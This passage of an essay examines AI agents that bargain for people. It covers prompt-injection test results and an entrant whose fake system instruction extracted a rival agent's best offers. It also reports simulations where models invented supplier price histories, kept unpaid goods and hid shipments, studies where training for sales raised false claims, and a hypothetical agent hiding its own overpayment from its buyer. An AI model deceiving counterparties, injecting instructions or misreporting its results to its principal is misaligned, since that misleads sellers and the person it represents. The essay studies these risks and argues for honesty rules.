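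A more suspicious group would be even less likely to listen to the one member who knows the decisive fact. Suppose a bicycle costs 80 and is worth 100 to the buyer if it is sound, but only 20 if the frame is cracked. The seller and three reviewers say it is sound, but a stranger writes that it is cracked. By buying, she gains 20 if the stranger is wrong and loses 60 if he is right. She should therefore take the warning seriously even though it is probably false, and walk away if the chance that he is right is above 25%.

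But a rival shop could send the same warning to win her business, much as some businesses in Microsoft's marketplace invented scares about their competitors. If her agent acts on every warning, she misses a gain of 20 each time one is false. Checking is better than trusting or doubting by default. If the chance of a crack is 25%, buying without a check and walking away are both worth nothing on average. Paying 5 for a reliable inspection, and buying only if the frame is sound, is worth 10 on average.

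### Tests of prompt injection

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions, but how well they resist depends on where the agent is working and how many times the attacker can try. The technology site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

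Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in agent tasks were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted from the same results that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic adds, however, that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

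TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the failure rate was low when an attack came directly through the chat, but higher when it came through tools and outside content. An attack hidden in a bicycle listing would be of the second kind.

Developers publish different results on prompt injection, which makes them difficult to compare. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published results for four kinds of agent work, including the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI had published one score, for connections to other services, and Google had published no injection results.

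An agent that resists attacks in all 129 test scenarios may still be vulnerable. If attacks worked 2.3% of the time, a test of that size would still find no successes about one time in 20. Even a rare success can be valuable to a seller, who can reuse the attack until the developer notices. A spending cap outside the model limits the damage, but a successful prompt injection could still make the agent buy the wrong product.

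These tests also cover only part of the problem. A seller who invents a rival offer, or simply answers first, isn't giving the agent an order, so a perfect injection score doesn't measure how well the agent would deal with that seller.

### When the counterparty is a person

Agents can use persuasion and false claims on people too, and they don't get tired. Suppose a buyer wants another 10 off the price, and each message has a 1% chance of getting it. If she haggles herself and gives up after five messages, she succeeds about 5% of the time. An agent that sends 140 messages, as many as Long sent to Claudius, would succeed about three-quarters of the time. A sensible seller would stop answering long before that, and a marketplace could limit how many messages an agent may send after a refusal.

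Language models can also be more convincing than people per message. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader argued for one of the options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to follow its advice more often than human persuaders did, although the humans earned a bonus for succeeding. It did better whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and the people it misled earned less. The advantage may be smaller in a sale, because someone selling his own bicycle knows more about it than a quiz-taker knows about an unfamiliar question. But the model is more than two years old, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

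People treat a counterparty differently when they know it is a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling them at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%.

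That would suggest that an honest agent is at a disadvantage with people, but an older bargaining experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) had people accept or refuse proposed splits of $10, where a refusal left both sides with nothing. Participants refused offers of $1 or $2 less often when a computer made them than when they believed a person had. If haggling works the same way, a bicycle seller might find a price of 65 insulting and refuse it from a human buyer, yet accept it from her agent. But he might take the agent's offer just as personally, because the agent is bargaining for a real person and the computer in the experiment wasn't.

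Current agents are willing to mislead the other side when they have a reason to. In vending-machine simulations in September 2026, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories for its suppliers and misled them about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The suppliers were simulated, so these results don't show how often such tactics would fool a person. A real wholesaler could check an invented price history against its invoices, but someone selling a single used bicycle has no such records.

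## Which traits make an effective negotiating agent

An agent that lies to simulated suppliers may be doing so only because its orders are to make money. A larger worry is that competition will make such agents common, whether or not any developer sets out to build them. The argument has four steps:

1. Training for chat rewards models for being agreeable, candid and trusting.
2. In bargaining, those traits give surplus to the other side.
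3. Principals choose agents that get better deals, and developers build what principals choose.
4. So competition will favour agents that are firmer, more guarded and perhaps less honest.

Each step holds in some settings and fails in others, and the claim about honesty is the least certain.

### How soft are chat models?

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gave language models different personalities by putting adjectives in their prompts. Telling agents to be unkind, cold and harsh had large effects, while telling them to be kind, warm and sympathetic did little, probably because training had already made them so cooperative. This result fits the first step, as does the small model that revealed its buyer's limit in most of its opening messages before Hua and colleagues retrained it.

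A polite agent can still make tough offers, though. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* tended to fix on prices at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, however strong or weak their position was. A buyer's agent like that might politely insist on paying 62 for the bicycle while three other buyers are waiting to pay 80.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared simulated disputes between buyers and sellers with human ones. GPT-4 scored lower as both buyer and seller the more agreeable its assigned personality was, but no personality trait predicted the human participants' scores. One possible reason is that a model treats "be agreeable" as an instruction to concede, while an agreeable person can still care about money.

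In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents played buyers asking for a refund. Highly agreeable agents had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. But the agreeable agents settled more often, and a buyer who gives up 40% of a refund still does better than one who gets nothing.

### The MIT negotiation competition

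Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran the largest test of this trade-off in February 2025. They invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and had the agents negotiate with each other, as in Axelrod's tournaments. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Each agent played both roles against every other agent, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

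The organisers scored agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, and how few messages they needed. They also scored the impression each agent left, using a questionnaire that the opposing agent filled in about fairness, the relationship and its own satisfaction.

GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. The table shows the average difference in an agent's own result when its prompt was rated 50 points higher. "Unclear" means the effect was not statistically significant.

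| Negotiation | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Used chair | +$3 | Unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | Unclear | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | Unclear | Unclear |

Warm agents typically got less from each deal but more overall, because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got more per deal in two of the four negotiations, but more overall only in the negotiation over the chair. When the two sides agreed on a contract, its total value to them was about the same however warm the agent was.

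The benefit of warmth therefore depends on how often talks fail, and between 25% and 37% of them failed in this competition. Suppose a firm agent gains 25 from each bicycle it buys but closes 60% of talks, while a warm agent gains 20 and closes 80%. The warm agent earns 16 per negotiation on average, and the firm agent earns 15. If both closed 98%, the firm agent would earn 24.5 and the warm agent 19.6. Deal rates that high are common in the newer experiments, including Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, so the result for warmth may not carry over to newer models.

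The differences are also small, with warmth and dominance together explaining 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. These differences matter to someone who negotiates hundreds of times, but a person buying one bicycle would hardly notice them.

### Winners and losers

The overall winner, NegoMate, owed its success mainly to preparation. Before making an offer, it worked through its role and goals, the importance of each issue, the prices it could accept, when to walk away, and what the other side probably wanted. It then compared several strategies. Its prompt also included an instruction to hide this reasoning from the other side. NegoMate earned more points in the contract negotiations than any other agent and left the second-best impression on its counterparties.

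An agent called The Art of the Deal was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and making a good impression.

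Inject+Voss used prompt injection. It sent a fake system instruction asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. If the other agent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. This hurt its ranking because the organisers counted impressions, but a bad impression may not matter in a one-off sale.

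The competition compared written strategies, so it gives little evidence of how chat models bargain by default. The organisers told every agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice. This may partly explain why prompts mattered here, while a request to be aggressive made no clear difference in Project Deal. The agents also negotiated only with other agents and had no future dealings to protect. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and so has to put up with rudeness.

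Tests on newer models haven't yet established whether warmth still helps agents negotiate. *PieArena* (2026) concludes that frontier agents negotiate about as well as MBA students, but that models differ in deception and perceived reputation, which deal results alone don't reveal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier models and purpose-built statistical agents in a bargaining game with more than two players. The statistical agents earned the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals, while the language models traded more conservatively.

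That can be reconciled with what happened to The Art of the Deal, because a rejected proposal is different from a failed negotiation. If a seller who turns down 65 will still consider 70, the buyer loses almost nothing by opening at 65. If he stops replying, she can lose everything she would have gained from the deal.

### Do people choose the agents that win?

The third step assumes that people can tell which agents get better deals. After the preliminary round, the MIT entrants learned how their agents had done compared with others and could rewrite their prompts. The agents of the 157 people who entered both rounds became less warm and more dominant on average. Yet warmth had raised earnings in the preliminary round, and dominance had made no clear difference. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had assumed a ruthless agent would do best.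 People may therefore choose tougher agents even where toughness doesn't get them better deals.

MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the companies that already use agents to negotiate with suppliers. These companies can compare agents' results more easily than a household can, but they will still need those suppliers next year. A company that judges agents only by this year's prices will favour agents that drive suppliers away.

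Some developers reward deception on purpose. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a research contest, describes a task in which agents earn one reward for the deal they reach and another for how well they deceive their opponent. A contest is a reasonable place to study deception, but the task shows that developers can design agents to mislead, so deception doesn't have to arise as a side effect of competition.

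Firmness also becomes less of an advantage as firm agents become common, because two agents that are both committed to taking 35 of the 40 get nothing. Flexible agents then start to do better. When companies compete on price, softer agents can earn their owners more even before firm agents become common.

### Does training to win produce lies?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the most worrying part of the argument. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For sales, the procedure was as follows:

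1. The model wrote two pitches for a real product, based on its Amazon description.
2. Twenty simulated customers with different biographies, played by GPT-4o-mini, said what they thought of the pitches and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.
4. They tested it on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

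False claims usually became more common after training, even though nothing in the procedure rewarded lying and the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The table shows how often GPT-4o found a problem before and after the second version of the training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
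|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. The 14% is the relative increase in Llama's rate of deceptive pitches, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, and its results varied by more than that. The 6.3% appears to come from the other version of the training, in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

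Lies also can't explain most of the trained Llama model's success. Its pitches beat the untrained version's about 56% of the time, but fewer than 3% of its pitches misrepresented the product. Human raters preferred the trained model's descriptions at nearly the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. A developer could probably discard the false pitches and keep most of the extra sales. Qwen also misrepresented products more often after training, although it gained almost no sales.

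When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose on average. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The experiment is decent evidence that training for approval can reduce honesty without anyone intending it, but weak evidence that the effect is large in sales.

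Training on bargaining itself gives a clearer result. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gain, with no reward for deception and a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Training it as only a buyer or only a seller made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. Training it in both roles together, by having it bargain with itself, led to one-sided deals and reduced the total gains.

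*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found a weaker effect in situations such as a customer asking for a refund that the company owes. One model deceived 21% of the time before training, 23–25% after training that favoured the business, and 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. The paper does not treat the small rise as a real increase, but warns that other kinds of training might produce one. In one example, honesty training led a model to make no false claims and refund a customer whose charging station had arrived without its power adapter.

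Lying more doesn't always make an agent more successful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other, and most deceived by default. Given explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5 put more deception into its bids but didn't win more often. *Evolving Deception* still concludes that deception wins when agents can improve through repeated competition. Selection might then favour agents that lie sparingly, which would also be harder to catch.

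### Can dishonesty spread to other tasks?

A model that learns to mislead sellers might also start misleading its own principal. El and Zou tested their models only on the tasks they trained them for, but other researchers have found that misconduct learned in one task can carry over to others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises several such studies. In one, after researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from none. In another, making just 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%.

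A profitable bluff about a bicycle is much milder than those plainly harmful examples, so the spread from bargaining may be smaller. A penalty for drifting from the original model is one possible defence. El and Zou cite research in which the penalty reduced the spread but made the model perform worse. The bargaining model in *Used Car Salesbots?* had such a penalty and still became less honest at the task it was learning.

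### Candid with one side, guarded with the other

A good agent needs to tell its principal everything relevant and tell the counterparty much less. These habits don't conflict. Lawyers practise both by following a single rule, which is to tell their clients the truth and keep their clients' secrets.

It is hard to keep an agent that lies to the counterparty from also lying to the person it represents. Suppose the agent paid 95 for a bicycle because it conceded too quickly, and the buyer asks whether it could have paid less. Saying no would get it a better rating than admitting the mistake. If the agent has learned to say whatever gets the best result from its listener, it has the same reason to mislead the buyer as it had to mislead the seller.

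Developers can't tell from bargaining practice alone what a model has learned. A model that stops revealing the buyer's price limit may have learned to keep it from the seller, to keep it from everyone, or to say whatever earns the reward. Its messages to the seller look the same in each case. Its behavior differs only when the buyer asks it a question, so developers need to include buyers' questions in both training and testing.

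*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* describes one explanation for the spread of bad habits, which is that a model maintains a "character" and narrow training can shift it as a whole. If so, the effect of training depends on the kind of character the examples suggest. Practice at declining to answer fits a trustworthy adviser, who would also be frank with her client, while practice at inventing rival offers fits a swindler. This gives developers a practical reason, besides fairness to sellers, to keep their honesty rules when they train agents to bargain.

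A principal can also divide the work between two copies of a model. The first receives the limit, chooses the offers and reports to the buyer. The second writes to the seller and receives only the next offer it may make, so it can't reveal that the limit is 100. This works well for a single price but less well for a contract with many terms, where the second copy needs information about what the buyer values.

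### Where each trait helps

| Trait | Helps the principal when | Hurts the principal when | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Talks often fail | A deal is nearly certain anyway | Counterparties usually benefit |
| Firmness | The other side can give way | Both sides refuse to move | Counterparties get less |
| Discretion | Only the price is open | The sides value different terms | Both can miss a better deal |
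| Suspicion | False claims are cheap to make | An unlikely claim is true | Honest strangers lose sales |
| Predictability | The known policy is firm | The known policy is to concede | Everyone using the same model shares the effect |
| Loyalty | Interests conflict | Several principals share something scarce | Outsiders pay if it extends to price-fixing |
| Stopping to ask | A mistake would be expensive | The other side won't wait | Counterparties face delays |

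Discretion can cost both sides money when they are negotiating over more than price. Suppose delivery on Monday instead of Friday is worth 15 more to the buyer and costs the seller 5 more. If the buyer's agent hides her preference for Monday, the two sides may agree on Friday and lose a joint gain of 10. If the agent reveals it, the seller learns that she is in a hurry and may charge more for it. The agent can instead ask the seller's price for each day without saying which one she prefers.

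Suspicion works best when it depends on who is speaking and why. Anthropic points out that human trust varies, and that courts discount testimony from interested parties. A buyer's agent should likewise want evidence when a seller says another buyer has offered 90, because the claim helps the seller. If he says the rear brake is worn, that is probably true, because admitting it hurts him. Anthropic thinks current models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives but don't tend to act on this without prompting, so for now a principal should instruct the agent to consider those incentives.

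Predictability is dangerous for a negotiating agent when the other side can count on it to concede. If an agent always raises its offer by 5 after a refusal, up to 100, a seller who knows this will keep refusing until it offers 100. Now suppose the agent opens at 80, and after each refusal there is a one in five chance that it buys elsewhere instead of raising its offer. If the item is worth 60 to the seller, he gains 20 by accepting 80. Holding out for 85 gives him a 0.8 chance of gaining 25, which is also worth 20 on average, and holding out for more is worth less. He therefore has no reason to refuse 80, even if he knows the agent's rule.

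Loyalty is the hardest trait for a user to check. Discretion can make checking harder, because a discreet agent may also not disclose its supplier's commission. Separate loyal agents can also leave their users worse off than one shared agent would, as in *Worse Together*.

Stopping to ask protects the principal from an agent that takes instructions too literally. Anthropic's example is "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and when the person needs them. But asking takes time. Suppose a buyer would gain 20 from a bicycle that fits and lose 60 on one that doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone else buys it while the agent waits for her reply. Asking is better than buying immediately if the chance of a bad fit is more than about 3%. Asking before the talks begin is better still, because a seller who hears "let me check with my client" learns that the buyer's limit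 might move.

### When visible fairness pays

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that an honest or fair disposition can be an advantage if others can see it, whereas the selection argument assumes it is only a handicap. A person who would feel guilty about cheating passes up some profitable chances to cheat. But people who recognise this will make deals with her that they would refuse to make with someone else, and those deals may be worth more than what she would have gained by cheating.

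A visible sense of fairness can also improve the price, because it works like a commitment. A seller who can see that the buyer would angrily refuse any price above 85 has no reason to ask for more.

Frank's argument depends on the signs of a good disposition being hard to fake. He pointed to expressions of emotion that people can't fully control, such as blushing. If cheats could easily copy these signs, the signs would soon be useless for judging someone's disposition.

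Even reliable signs don't drive out all the cheats, because reading them takes effort. In the sale at 80, where buyer and seller each send their half without seeing the other's, the seller gains 20 from an honest buyer and loses 60 to a cheat. Suppose he can pay 5 to find out whether a buyer is honest. Checking is better than refusing to trade if more than a quarter of buyers are honest. But when more than about 92% are honest, trusting everyone is better than checking, so cheats can profit again. Frank likewise expected honest and dishonest people to coexist.

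A friendly tone is a poor signal from an AI agent because it takes no effort to produce. Therapist 2.0 expressed sympathy while under orders to extract as much value as possible, and its counterparties still rated it well. If agents learn to discount sympathetic words, warmth should lose some of the advantage it had in the MIT competition.

A rule against inventing rival offers would be a harder signal to fake if the developer built it into every copy of the agent, no customer's prompt could switch it off, and outside tests confirmed it. Such a rule is costly because the developer loses customers who want an agent that invents offers. A developer that secretly allowed such lies would have to keep the secret across millions of negotiations, any of which a seller might check.
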